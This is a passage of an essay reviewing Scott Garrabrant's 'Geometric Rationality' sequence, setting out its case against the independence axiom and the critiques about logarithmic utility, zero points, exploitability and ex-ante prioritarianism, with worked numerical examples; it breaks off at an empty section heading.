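# Garrabrant's Geometric Rationality: Critiques, Replies and Later Developments

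## What Garrabrant proposed and how it was first received

Geometric rationality is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. The standard advice is to weight each possible result by its probability and add. Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, a sequence of eight posts on the web forum LessWrong, argued that it is often better to multiply. The name covers Nash bargaining, Kelly betting, Thompson sampling (trying each option with the probability that it is the best one) and, arguably, Bayesian updating. Few people object to these techniques, and the dispute is mostly about Garrabrant's conclusion from them that a rational agent may break the independence axiom, one of the four conditions behind expected utility theory.

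### Expected utility and the independence axiom

In this literature, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Applying for a job or deciding to move house is a lottery in this sense. Each outcome is assigned a number, called its utility. The lottery's expected utility, E, is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. For example, a lottery with an even chance of utility 4 or utility 16 has an expected utility of 10.

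The usual reason for ranking lotteries this way comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who started from preferences alone and imposed four conditions on them, the VNM axioms. Write A ⪯ B for "B is at least as good as A". Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C. Continuity means that if A ⪯ B ⪯ C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, which rules out infinitely good or bad outcomes. Independence is the condition that, for any third lottery C and any probability p below 1,

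A ⪯ B if and only if pC + (1 − p)A ⪯ pC + (1 − p)B.

In words, mixing a third lottery C into options A and B at the same probability never changes which of the two the agent prefers. The rationale is that the choice between A and B matters only if C does not come up, and in that case the agent faces the same choice it would have faced without C.

An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. The function is not unique, since adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the preferences. Such an agent also never strictly prefers a lottery to the best of its outcomes, because a weighted average of utilities cannot exceed the largest of them.

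### The geometric expectation

The geometric expectation, G, replaces the sum with a product: raise each value to the power of its probability, then multiply. For the even chance of 4 or 16,

G = 4^½ × 16^½ = 2 × 4 = 8,

a little under the arithmetic 10. The values must not be negative. G equals E only when all the possible values are the same, so spread always costs something, and a single outcome worth 0 pulls the whole product down to 0 however small its probability.

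The geometric expectation, G, can also be calculated by averaging the logarithms of the values and then exponentiating. Exponentiating preserves order, so the option with the highest G also has the highest expected logarithm, and most textbooks work with the logarithm. Garrabrant thinks this treats the wrong quantity as basic. The geometric expectation of a sum of dollars is itself a sum of dollars, but the expected logarithm is in units he cannot make sense of ("What even is a log dollar?"). He sees no more reason to define a multiplicative average through an additive one than to define x × y as the exponential of ln x + ln y. Choosing one formulation over the other doesn't change any decision, and the first line of criticism started from this fact.

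Kelly betting means sizing bets to maximize the geometric expectation of total wealth. Take a coin that lands heads six times in ten, and a bookmaker who pays even money. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of their wealth on heads ends up with either 1 + f or 1 − f times what they had, so

E = 0.6(1 + f) + 0.4(1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f

G = (1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4.

E is highest at f = 1, which means staking everything every time. G is highest at f = 0.2, where it is about 1.02, or 2% growth per bet. After ten rounds, the bettor who stakes everything has a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times the starting sum, and otherwise has nothing. The familiar argument for Kelly betting is that, given enough time, Kelly bettors almost certainly end up with all the money. Garrabrant argues instead from fairness. He treats a bettor's rival hypotheses as something like subagents, each with a claim to some of the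 bettor's money, and objects to letting the most probable one spend all of it.

Nash bargaining applies the same arithmetic to people by choosing the option that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without agreement. Suppose Ann and Ben must agree on who gets a single concert ticket or else lose it, and each values the ticket at 1 and going without at 0. Giving it to either one yields a product of 1 × 0 = 0. Flipping a fair coin gives each an expected utility of ½, for a product of ¼. The coin flip is therefore the best option under Nash bargaining, whereas all three options tie if the utilities are added.

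Another attraction of the product is that nobody has to decide how much of Ann's happiness equals how much of Ben's. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a plain December 2025 retelling of the sequence, compares this to paying one person in dollars and another in yen. The product is in dollar-yen, an absurd unit, but the same option maximizes it at any exchange rate. But changing what counts as zero for either person can change the answer.

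Garrabrant opened the sequence by imagining someone who chooses for a whole population from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which person they will be. A utilitarian would maximize the average of everyone's expected utility, while an egalitarian would maximize the lowest. Both need a common scale for different people's utilities, which preferences do not provide, and either rule gives bad results if the scale is badly chosen. If Cookie Monster gets a vast utility from each cookie, the utilitarian bakes for him and neglects everyone else. If Oscar the Grouch can never get more than a little utility from anything, the egalitarian spends nearly everything on raising his utility slightly. Nash bargaining needs only a weight and a zero point for each person, not a common scale.

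The same post shows that the three rules can be made to agree if randomizing is allowed and everyone can gain at once. The utilities are rescaled so that each person gets exactly 1 from the Nash choice. At 1 the logarithm has the same slope as the number itself, so a small shift toward any option with higher average utility would also raise the average logarithm. But the Nash choice already has the highest average logarithm, so no option can give an average above 1 or give the worst-off person more than 1. The result is neat, but it is a limited answer to the problem of comparing people, because the scale depends on the available options and a new option can change it.

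### Two layers of averaging

In the seventh post, "Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational", Garrabrant turned this into a formal definition. Write E(U, L) for the expected utility of lottery L according to the utility function U. A preference ordering is geometrically rational if there is some probability distribution over utility functions, with values in a fixed interval, such that

L ⪯ M if and only if G over U of E(U, L) ≤ G over U of E(U, M).

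The inner average is arithmetic and gives a lottery's expected utility under each utility function, as in the orthodox theory. The outer average is geometric and is taken across the utility functions, which may represent different people or one person's different concerns. If the distribution puts all its weight on a single utility function, the outer average equals that function's expected utility, so the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer. Under mild assumptions, then, every VNM agent is geometrically rational, but some geometrically rational agents are not VNM agents.

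The order of the two averages matters because a lottery can score higher than all of its outcomes only if expectations are taken first. In the ticket case, taking expectations first gives Ann ½ and Ben ½, and the geometric average of those is ½. Taking the geometric average for each outcome first gives 0 whether Ann or Ben gets the ticket, so the expectation for the coin flip is also 0.

It also breaks independence, as the ticket example shows. "Ann gets it" and "Ben gets it" are equally good, both scoring 0. Mixing each with "Ben gets it" at probability ½ turns the first into the coin flip, which scores ½, but the second stays the same and still scores 0, so the two no longer tie. Garrabrant's own example is a married couple whose choice between two cities flips when a third becomes possible.

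Garrabrant wrote that the definition was not good enough, confined it to that one post, and said that he still wished to be vague about geometric rationality in general. When a reader asked how Kelly betting fitted in, he replied that the definition was more centrally about Nash bargaining. The definition also does not specify when to add and when to multiply. One commenter on the sequence thought this might be the key question for anyone hoping to use the idea, and suggested adding within groups whose members are willing to sacrifice for one another and multiplying between groups. "Geometric rationality" can therefore mean either a general habit of multiplying or the strict definition, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

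### Publication and reception

Garrabrant published the first seven posts one a day from November 21 to November 27, 2022, and the eighth on December 21. Readers liked them, and by November 2025 their scores, LessWrong's weighted tally of votes, ranged from 60 to 191. "Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority", the post on Kelly betting, had the highest score, and "Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational", the post against independence, had 185. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, which reports LessWrong's retrospective vote on the best writing of 2022, ranks "Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority" 17th among 168 finalists, out of 5,330 posts published that year. It ranks the opening post, "Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism", 121st. "Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational" was not a finalist.

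That post drew the most discussion of the eight, with 27 comments. One reader called it the only argument for rejecting a VNM axiom they had ever found compelling, and was glad to see a solid theoretical grounding for their own thoughts. Garrabrant replied that he did not think he had much "solid theoretical grounding". He had put together a number of related concepts and had been holding the sequence back in the hope of developing a theory. He gave up on that and posted what he had "in response to the community wanting orientation around FTX".

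FTX was Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. He was a prominent donor to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members on LessWrong. *Sadly FTX* recounts how the exchange and his trading firm, Alameda Research, had collapsed earlier that November. *A Personal Statement on FTX*, posted on the movement's forum, judged it more likely than not that senior leadership had used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda.

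The last post, "Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality", shows most clearly how all this bears on averages. Garrabrant claims there that evolution inclined people towards geometric rationality and that the habits of thought around LessWrong had pulled readers too far from it. One such habit is to argue that, because the logarithm is nearly a straight line over short distances, somebody who adds a little to a very large pot should maximize the expected size of the addition. On this argument, a donor who regards effective altruism as one big pot of money should take any bet with a positive expected return, however risky. Garrabrant replies that donors make highly correlated decisions, so a donor who is considering a gamble cannot treat the rest of the pot as fixed.

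Garrabrant also attributes the drift to two beliefs about the end of the world. The first is that only a few rounds of betting remain, in which case long-run arguments for Kelly betting lose their force, there is no time to benefit from exploration, and cooperation is harder to sustain. He answers that Kelly betting is defensible on grounds of fairness even for a single round, and that the last round is a poor moment to abandon a lifelong strategy. The second is that humanity will probably fail at its most important task, so it seems to make sense to gamble on being lucky. He answers that the best hope for people who think everything is doomed is that they are mistaken, and in that case drastic unilateral gambles do harm. The remaining source is the argument from utility theory that anyone without a utility function can be led into a series of trades that ends in a certain loss. He thinks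 this argument does not apply to agents that stick to a plan made before they learned what they now know.

Garrabrant called his own case "far from sound" and some of its arguments "rather weak". For the evolutionary part, he cited the long-run success of Kelly bettors, people's apparent aversion to risk, and their tendency to match the frequency of their guesses to the frequency of events, even though always guessing the most likely event would score better. He had not studied the data in depth and asked whether someone else would. Risk aversion is weak evidence, since an ordinary utility function that flattens out as wealth grows also predicts it. He ended the post with a broader admission that "I don't have the math." He wrote that several of the posts had been propaganda that did not draw attention to the flaws, and that he had no account of where the zero points come from. He was reacting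 to a flawed theory and suggesting where a better one might be found.

In a mathematical question posted in April 2023, Garrabrant wrote that he had recently come to reject independence and was playing with weaker versions of the axiom. The question drew 36 comments, more than any post in the sequence. Others have continued the discussion. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes the ideas as intriguing and the original explanation as hard to follow, and *On The Independence Axiom*, another LessWrong essay, argues that dropping independence does not make an agent irrational or exploitable. Critics have raised three main objections: that the proposal is only expected utility with a logarithm, that an agent without the independence axiom is open to exploitation, and that the proposal's use in designing AI systems is unclear.

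## Is it only expected utility with a logarithm?

The objection that geometric rationality is an old rule under a new name starts from two lines of algebra. Let u be the value an agent gives to each outcome, always above zero, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities. Then

G[u] = u₁^p₁ × u₂^p₂ × …

log G[u] = p₁ log u₁ + p₂ log u₂ + … = E[log u].

The logarithm preserves order, so G[u] and E[log u] rank lotteries identically. An agent that maximizes G[u] therefore accepts the same bets as an expected utility maximizer whose utility function is log u, and it satisfies all four VNM axioms. On this view, Garrabrant is advising people to value things logarithmically, an idea Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738, rather than offering a rival theory of rationality.

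Garrabrant never disputed the algebra. In introducing the sequence, Garrabrant noted that its techniques can equally well be described in terms of expected logarithms.

A favorite example of Ole Peters, a physicist who writes about economics, makes the equivalence easy to overlook. A fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails, so

E = ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

G = √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

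The expected gain is 5% per toss, yet one head and one tail, in either order, leave the player with 90% of the starting sum. A starting sum of $100 has an expected value of about $13,000 after 100 tosses, but a player who gets fifty heads and fifty tails is left with 52 cents. Nearly all of the expected value comes from a few very lucky runs.

The coin bet is a good argument against maximizing expected wealth when the bettor stakes everything each time, but not against maximizing expected utility. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth also declines the bet, because the expected change in their utility is ½ log 1.5 + ½ log 0.6, or about −0.053.

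### Goodness and averaging

In April 2024 Alfred Harwood asked whether people who judge actions by their consequences should maximize G instead of E. He posted the essay on LessWrong and, two days later, on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* Harwood treats deciding how good each outcome is and deciding how to average over uncertain outcomes as separate choices. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on how good everything is, but Alice averages arithmetically and Bob geometrically. They will act differently, and Harwood finds it weird to say that Bob is really maximizing some other utility function when the two had already agreed on one.

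A commenter on the LessWrong version thought this was a mistake. The VNM approach starts with behavior and defines "utility" as the function whose ordinary expectation that behavior maximizes, so maximizing the geometric expectation of utility would be a contradiction in terms. Harwood replied that he meant utility in the normative sense, as the goodness of an outcome, rather than in the descriptive sense of a function inferred from choices. The Forum version has a footnote making this distinction.

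In reply, the critic imagined someone programming a robot to act for you and asking you to score various outcomes. You would first want to know how the robot was going to average the scores. Say you are indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. If the robot uses E, you could score the worst, middling and best outcomes 4, 10 and 16. If it uses G, the scores for the same preferences could be 4, 8 and 16. The right scores therefore depend on the averaging rule, and the critic thought it simpler to fix the rule as arithmetic and put everything else into the scores.

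Harwood answered that some behavior has no arithmetic description. His examples were an outcome to be avoided at all costs, which G can represent with a value of zero, and Garrabrant's agent that prefers a lottery to every definite outcome. The critic pointed out that G alone cannot produce that preference either, and Harwood agreed.

The robot argument seems right where choices between gambles are the only evidence of what somebody values. It is weaker where goodness has its own scale. Lives can be counted without asking anybody to gamble, and two doctors who agree that saving ten people is ten times as good as saving one may still disagree about whether to risk the one for a chance to save the ten. Harwood, in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, adds that logarithmic utility is itself a moral commitment, because it implies that saving a person counts for less when ten billion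 others are alive than when nine billion are. A doctor may choose cautiously without believing that. A defender of expected utility can still write the cautious doctor's choices as a logarithm, in which case the two sides agree on everything the doctor will do but disagree about why. Another commenter pointed out that the mathematics cannot settle this, because being able to construct utilities from preferences does not show that preferences are more basic.

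### Other averages

The robot's owner could have handled many other rules. The LessWrong user StrivingForLegibility published a theorem to this effect in November 2024, in the post *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, and announced it in the comments under Garrabrant's *The Geometric Expectation* (2022). A reader there had asked why nobody was proposing a "harmonic rationality" if arithmetic and geometric means are so good.

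The theorem concerns what mathematicians call quasi-arithmetic means. Take a continuous function f that always rises. Apply it to each value, take the ordinary expectation, then undo f:

M[u] = f⁻¹(E[f(u)]).

M is E if f(u) = u, G if f is the logarithm, and the harmonic expectation, H, if f(u) = −1/u. For an even chance of 4 or 16, E is 10, G is 8 and H is 6.4.

Any VNM agent with utility function v can also be described as maximizing M, by relabeling its outcomes with u = f⁻¹(v), after shifting and rescaling v if some of its values are outside f's range. Then M[u] = f⁻¹(E[v]), which increases with E[v], so the relabeled agent ranks every lottery as before. Conversely, any agent that maximizes M[u] also maximizes E[f(u)]. When each average is used alone, then, they all describe the same set of possible agents. For example, the owner of a robot that maximizes the harmonic mean would assign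 the outcomes 4, 6.4 and 16 and get the same behavior.

This is the critic's point in general form, and it counts against anyone who presents G by itself as a more rational way to choose than E. The theorem would equally allow a textbook to start from G and derive E, so it doesn't make E more fundamental than the rest of the family. StrivingForLegibility also concluded that formalizing geometric rationality requires Garrabrant's two-layer rule, which is outside the family.

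### Why the two-layer rule escapes

Garrabrant's formal definition takes an arithmetic expectation for each utility function and then a geometric one across the utility functions. Its logarithm is

log G over U of E(U, L) = E over U of log E(U, L).

The logarithm is now between two expectations. It applies to each person's expected utility, which already includes the probabilities, so relabeling the outcomes cannot move it inside that expectation.

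Suppose Alice and Bob both want the only hat. Each values having it at 1 and going without at 0, and they count equally. This is the concert ticket again, except that the coin may be biased. If Alice gets the hat with probability p, her expected utility is p and Bob's is 1 − p, so the lottery scores

√(p(1 − p)).

The score is 0 when either of them gets the hat for certain, 0.3 when Alice has a 10% or a 90% chance, and 0.5, its highest, when the coin is fair.

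No utility function over who gets the hat, logarithmic or otherwise, makes the fair coin strictly best for an ordinary expected utility maximizer. Suppose it assigns a to "Alice has the hat" and b to "Bob has the hat". A lottery that gives Alice the hat with probability p is then worth pa + (1 − p)b. Whatever a and b are, this is a straight line in p, so it is highest at one end unless it is flat, in which case every coin is equally good. Replacing E with G or H doesn't help, because each is an increasing function of some such line.

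Garrabrant's married couple would choose Boston over Atlanta if those were the only options, but once they have an 80% chance of a job in California, they plan on Atlanta as the fallback. One reader suggested getting around this by including the job offer in the description of the outcome, so that Atlanta without an offer can have a different utility from Atlanta with one. That gives the couple an ordinary utility function again, but I doubt it can be the right one in the third-person sense the proposal needs. If the chance of the job were tiny, the couple would still choose Boston under the geometric rule when no offer came, so their choice depends on how likely the offer was as well as on whether it arrived. To capture that, the outcome would have to include the odds of the lottery that produced it, and once outcomes can include their own odds, almost any pattern of choice counts as maximizing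 expected utility.

Garrabrant conceded in the comments that Kelly betting can be written as maximizing a utility function logarithmic in wealth, and so can be seen as VNM rational. The charge that geometric rationality only relabels expected utility is therefore correct about Kelly betting, the most popular part of the sequence, but not about the bargaining rule that the case against independence rests on. This does not settle whether an agent is worse off for violating independence.

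### Where zero is

Maximizing G is equivalent to maximizing expected utility with a logarithm, but the ranking of options still depends on where zero is set. An even chance of 1 or 9 has G = √9 = 3, so a sure 4 beats it. If 100 is added to every outcome, the lottery scores √(101 × 109) ≈ 104.9 and the sure thing scores 104, so the lottery wins. The ranking flips when the amount added passes 3.5. E is higher for the lottery whatever amount is added, at 5 to 4 with nothing added and 105 to 104 with 100 added.

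G depends on the ratios between utilities. Going from 1 to 9 is a ninefold rise. Moving zero down by 100 turns this into a rise from 101 to 109, which is about 8%, and the logarithm is nearly straight over that range. The lower zero is placed, the more closely a geometric maximizer resembles an arithmetic one.

Adding a constant to all of a VNM agent's utilities doesn't change its preferences, so those preferences can't determine where zero should go. Taking the geometric expectation of such utilities therefore requires a zero from some other source, and so does the two-layer rule. Suppose Alice's utilities are 1 without the hat and 2 with it, which describe the same preferences as 0 and 1. The score becomes √((1 + p)(1 − p)), which is highest at p = 0, so Bob gets the hat every time. If Alice's utility is c without the hat and c + 1 with it, for some c between 0 and 1, the score is highest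 when her chance of getting the hat is (1 − c)/2, so the fair coin was a result of setting both zeros at "no hat".

With money, zero has an obvious meaning, but one can still apply the rule to the wrong quantity. A commenter under *The Geometric Expectation* considered a coin flip that pays one cent or $100. The geometric average of the prizes is $1, an absurdly low price for the bet. For someone who starts with $1,000, the geometric average of final wealth is $1,048.81, a little below the arithmetic average of $1,050. Another reader replied that you maximize your bank account, not the addition to it. That works for bank accounts, but the corresponding total is less clear for happiness, or for how much somebody wants to live in Boston.

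The difficulty recurs in Harwood's own example. He imagines a woman who believes that utility is the logarithm of wealth and then asks which way to average it. He thinks that if she chooses G, it is odd to describe her as maximizing the expected logarithm of a logarithm. But if she uses G, counting her wealth in cents instead of dollars can change which gambles she takes, because it adds the same constant to all her utilities.

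Negative values are a worse problem. Commenters on *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* worked through two cases. If every outcome is negative, the minus signs factor out and the geometric expectation is an ordinary negative number. A riskier option can then rank higher, since an even chance of −1 or −9 scores −3 and beats a sure −4. If some outcomes are negative and others positive, the result is generally a complex number, and complex numbers have no natural order from worse to better. Anyone who thinks that some lives contain more suffering than good will regularly face such mixtures.

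One suggested fix for negative utilities is to map them to numbers between 0 and 1, and positive utilities to numbers above 1. The commenter who described it saw no benefit over ordinary expected value, and there is none with the natural mapping, which replaces each utility u with e^u. Then G[e^u] = e^(E[u]), which ranks lotteries exactly as E[u] does.

A reader of Garrabrant's post offered a different reply: if utilities are bounded, as many people think they should be, a constant can be added to make them all positive. Someone else asked how much to add, since the geometric choice depends on the constant. I have not seen a good answer in the thread's terms. The obvious candidate is to set the worst possible outcome at zero, but that runs into the problem with zeros.

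Because one outcome worth 0 makes the whole product 0, a 1% chance of extinction with a 99% chance of doubling the population ties with a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of doubling it. If a careful reasoner never gives any event a probability of exactly zero, every real option has some chance of the worst outcome, so they all tie. Harwood proposes replacing 0 with a tiny positive number and seeing which option scores highest as that number shrinks. In effect, the agent picks the option with the lowest probability of a zero outcome and considers the other outcomes only to break ties.

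This restores a sensible ranking of the two extinction gambles, but it still violates the continuity axiom, because no prize can justify even the smallest chance of ruin. Harwood's paper describes a choice between losing 99.9% of the population for certain and taking a one in 10^100,000 risk of extinction, with an arbitrarily large population if extinction is avoided. Under the geometric rule, the certain loss is better. The rule therefore differs from expected utility with finite values, and the relabeling objection fails here too, though few people would want this difference.

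*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* treats the problem of zeros and negative values as unresolved. Garrabrant restricts the method to natural features, things like dollars or coconuts that cannot fall below zero, but *Unpacking* finds this unsatisfactory because a stock of coconuts can still shrink. Nash bargaining supplies its own zero point, but two losses measured from it multiply to a positive number, so options that leave people worse off have to be excluded first. Bargaining between groups adds further complications.

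### Harwood's two verdicts

Harwood initially hoped that G would replace E. Expected utility maximizers are vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which they are persuaded to give up utility for a minute chance of an enormous reward. Geometric maximizers are much harder to persuade. If a bet has a 1% chance of success and failure loses a tenth of current utility, an expected utility maximizer needs a potential gain of 9.9 times current utility to accept it, while a geometric maximizer needs nearly 34,000 times. But geometric maximizers will give up almost anything to avoid a slight risk of zero utility. Harwood compares the exercise to pushing a lump around under a carpet, and found the two kinds of fanaticism about equally unattractive.

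Harwood also acknowledges that the zero point affects moral choices. In the paper, a starship captain can save 40,000 of 500,000 endangered passengers for certain or take a 10% chance of saving them all. Another 500,000 people in his fleet are safe. The geometric average of survivors is 540,000 for the safe plan and about 536,000 for the gamble, so the captain should play safe. If a second fleet of a million people, light years away, is still intact, the figures become 1,540,000 and about 1,544,000, and he should gamble. Harwood grants that it looks absurd for the decision to depend on people it cannot affect, but he partly defends it by arguing that a conservationist might reasonably take more risks with a colony of rare parrots after learning of another colony elsewhere. He notes in the post that an expected utility maximizer whose utility is not linear in the number of lives has the same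 sensitivity.

The post's hardest case involves the last 1,000 people on Earth. Option A gives a 51% chance that all of them survive and a 49% chance that all die. Under option B, 500 people chosen at random survive for certain. Each person has a 51% chance of living under A and a 50% chance under B, so if they voted for their own survival, all of them would choose A. B is better under the geometric rule, because A might leave nobody alive. Harwood says only that B is not obviously wrong.

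The paper is more favorable to G. Harwood still lists the failure of continuity and the dependence on bystanders as drawbacks, but argues that the reasons for E are not overwhelming and that most ethical decisions are better modeled as repeated, compounding risks. A large group that shares its winnings and losses can rely on the arithmetic average. Even partial sharing helps. If winners of the 1.5/0.6 coin give half their gains to the losers, the multipliers become 1.25 and 0.85, and G rises from 0.949 to about 1.03. Humanity as a whole has nobody to share with. An arithmetic maximizer must accept a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling all the goodness in the universe and a 49% chance of destroying it forever, and must accept again each time the offer is repeated.

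That is a strong reason not to maximize the expected amount of goodness, but a weaker reason to abandon expected utility theory. A planner whose utility is the square root of the number of survivors satisfies every VNM axiom and also picks option B for the last 1,000 people, with an expected utility of 22.4 versus 16.1.

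## Can an agent that rejects independence be exploited?

The usual argument against violating a VNM axiom is that the agent could be exploited. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, sets out this argument in two steps. Anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility violates at least one of the axioms, and anyone who violates an axiom is disposed to make a series of choices that is sure to leave them worse off than they could have been. Garrabrant accepts the first step but denies that the second holds for the independence axiom. He bases his argument on the example of the married couple choosing where to live.

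### Alice and Bob choose a city

Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and they plan to stay wherever they settle for the rest of their lives. They think there is an 80% chance that Bob will be offered a job in California. Garrabrant gave no utilities, so the numbers here are illustrative and give Alice and Bob equal weight.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
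| Bob | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

With equal weights, the geometric average is the square root of the product, so the product gives the same ranking. If California were out of the question, the couple would choose Boston. With an 80% chance of California, they have to compare two plans:

Atlanta as the fallback: Alice 0.36, Bob 0.84, product 0.3024

Boston as the fallback: Alice 0.30, Bob 0.92, product 0.276.

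Atlanta is now better because the product depends on proportional changes, and making Atlanta the fallback raises Alice's expected utility by a fifth but lowers Bob's by only about 9%. Without California, the same move would double Alice's utility but cut Bob's by two thirds. With these numbers, the preferred fallback changes when the chance of California passes 25%. Any such change violates independence, because both plans contain California at the same probability.

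A trader can exploit a couple who look at their options afresh each time. Suppose their fallback is Boston, and they pay the trader a penny to change it to Atlanta. If the California offer comes, they go there. If it doesn't, they compare the two remaining cities, prefer Boston, and pay a second penny to switch back. Either way they end up where their original plan would have taken them, but one or two pennies poorer, which makes this a Dutch book.

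Garrabrant replies that his couple would refuse the second trade. They are happy to move to Atlanta, because Bob does so well in the worlds where the offer comes that he can accept a loss in this one. They are updateless, so when they learn that California is impossible, they don't start acting as if it had never been possible. Garrabrant applies this even to a couple who never discussed a fallback. Suppose Bob gets the job, but the money disappears overnight and the employer withdraws the offer. The couple can still ask which fallback they would have chosen in advance, and go to Atlanta.

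A commenter was unsure what "prefer" could mean if the couple prefer Boston to Atlanta but turn down every chance to swap Atlanta for Boston. Garrabrant answered that Atlanta alone is not good enough for Bob to be fair, but a good chance of California with Atlanta as the fallback is. On this reading, the couple rank whole plans, and "Boston over Atlanta" describes what they would do if nothing else had ever been possible. This makes the position consistent, but predicting the couple's choice now requires knowing what might have happened to them and didn't, as well as their tastes and present options.

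### Objections to the example

Writing the job offer into the outcome, as one reader suggested, doesn't reproduce the couple's behavior, because their choice of fallback also depends on how likely the offer was. Adding the two utilities with fixed weights fails too, because Atlanta beats Boston only if Alice's utility counts for more than 1⅓ times as much as Bob's, and Boston wins only if it counts for less.

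Side payments are a more serious difficulty. A commenter proposed a contract under which Bob more than compensates Alice for moving to Boston if the offer falls through. Boston gives them 0.9 in total and Atlanta 0.8. If utility could pass between them one for one, they could move to Boston and Bob could hand over 0.35. That would leave Alice with 0.65 and Bob with 0.25, which is better for both than Atlanta. Garrabrant agreed that a couple who can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate should maximize the sum. He had picked a big decision so that compensation would not obviously be possible. The example therefore supports dropping independence only where people can't make up each other's losses. That is plausibly true of choosing where to spend the rest of one's life, but in many commercial bargains people can compensate each other.

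One reader thought the couple were favoring the wrong person. If the offer doesn't come, Bob has had the bad luck, and the reader found it more natural to give the unlucky person more. The reader expected this to restore independence, and it does if the couple calculate the product for each possible outcome and then take the expectation. Boston's 0.18 then beats Atlanta's 0.12 as a fallback whatever the chance of California. So the couple violate independence because they apply fairness to each person's prospects instead of to what each person ends up with.

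Garrabrant told a critic that he was describing the couple's preferences, not Alice's or Bob's, and asked why anyone who thinks Bob can have preferences should deny that the couple can. Closed Limelike Curves, a LessWrong user, answered that a rule that turns several people's wishes into one choice is normally called a social choice function, and that such functions don't behave like preferences. Such a rule may be inefficient for good practical reasons, such as people lying under a better one, but calling it a kind of rationality encourages readers to reject the VNM axioms by mistake. The same user cited Harsanyi's theorem in favor of adding utilities, though the theorem assumes that the group obeys the VNM axioms and so can't be used to defend them.

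Garrabrant's original post extends the idea from couples to individuals. He thinks it makes sense for one person to treat their competing concerns the way the couple treats Alice and Bob. The objection is right that a committee violating independence doesn't show that an individual may do so. But it has little bearing on exploitation, because a couple with a joint bank account can lose money to a trader whatever their decision rule is called.

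### A loss for everyone

A commenter linked the couple's rule to a form of prioritarianism that has a more severe version of the same problem. Prioritarianism is the view in ethics that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It usually applies a function f, which rises more and more slowly, to each person's well-being and then adds up the results. When outcomes are uncertain, ex-post prioritarianism applies f to how well off each person ends up and then takes the expectation, while ex-ante prioritarianism applies f to each person's expected well-being. Taking the logarithm of the two-layer geometric rule gives ex-ante prioritarianism, with the logarithm as f and a weight for each person.

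The ex-ante version has an apparent advantage. Suppose Alice can have either 4 for certain or a gamble with an even chance of 9 or 1. The ex-post rule with logarithms picks the 4, even though the gamble gives her an expected 5 and affects nobody else. The ex-ante rule picks the gamble. Johan Gustafsson's *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (2022) argues that this advantage disappears when choices come after the uncertainty has been resolved.

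A simple example illustrates his case. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, then divides some benefit between Alice and Bob. It can give them 4 each whatever the result. Alternatively, it can give Alice 9 and Bob 1 if the coin landed heads, or the reverse if it landed tails.

| Plan | Alice's expectation | Bob's expectation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split both times | 4 | 4 | 16 |
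| Unequal split on heads only | 6.5 | 2.5 | 16.25 |
| Unequal split on tails only | 2.5 | 6.5 | 16.25 |
| Unequal split both times | 5 | 5 | 25 |

After the toss, nothing is uncertain. The equal split has a product of 16 and the unequal one 9, so an agent that reconsiders its options chooses the equal split whichever way the coin fell, and Alice and Bob each get 4. Before the toss, they would both have voted for the unequal plan, which gave each of them an expected 5.

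This is a stronger objection than the two pennies. It doesn't require a trader who makes well-timed offers, and Alice and Bob have no conflict for a contract to resolve, because they want the same plan before the toss. It also doesn't depend on the logarithm. Gustafsson shows that similar numbers exist for any f that gives priority to the worse off, provided the agent makes each choice as if the remaining options were the whole problem. Alice and Bob could also be two concerns of a single person, who would then predictably end up worse on both.

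An updateless agent avoids the loss by choosing the unequal plan before the toss and keeping to it. One problem Gustafsson raises is that it is unclear which earlier moment the agent should plan from. The start of the example is arbitrary, because a longer account would begin earlier. Planning from each agent's own first choice also fails. If Alice chooses after heads and Bob chooses after tails, and neither has faced a choice before, both pick the equal split and the loss returns. Planning from the beginning of time would avoid this, but some of the people affected might never have existed, and it is doubtful that they had an expected level of well-being at that point.

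The couple face a version of this problem. Suppose they must name a single fallback city to cover every way Bob's application could fail. When he applies, his chance of success is 10%, and Boston is the better choice. After a good interview, that chance rises to 80%, and Atlanta is better. If the offer then falls through, "do what you would have planned" could mean Boston or Atlanta, depending on which earlier plan counts. Garrabrant's story about the withdrawn offer suggests going back to before the couple learned anything relevant, but it doesn't specify how far back that is.

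The other problem is that the agent no longer gives priority to the worse off. After heads, it knowingly takes 3 from Bob, leaving him with 1, to give 5 to Alice. Gustafsson thinks it strange to give any weight to expectations from before the toss once everyone knows the result. This should embarrass a prioritarian more than Garrabrant, because he says openly that the couple's preference for fairness is non-local and depends on what happens in other possible worlds. Bob lost a fair bet that he would have wanted to take. Whether that is a good enough answer to him after the toss is a moral question that the mathematics doesn't settle.

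### Keeping to the plan

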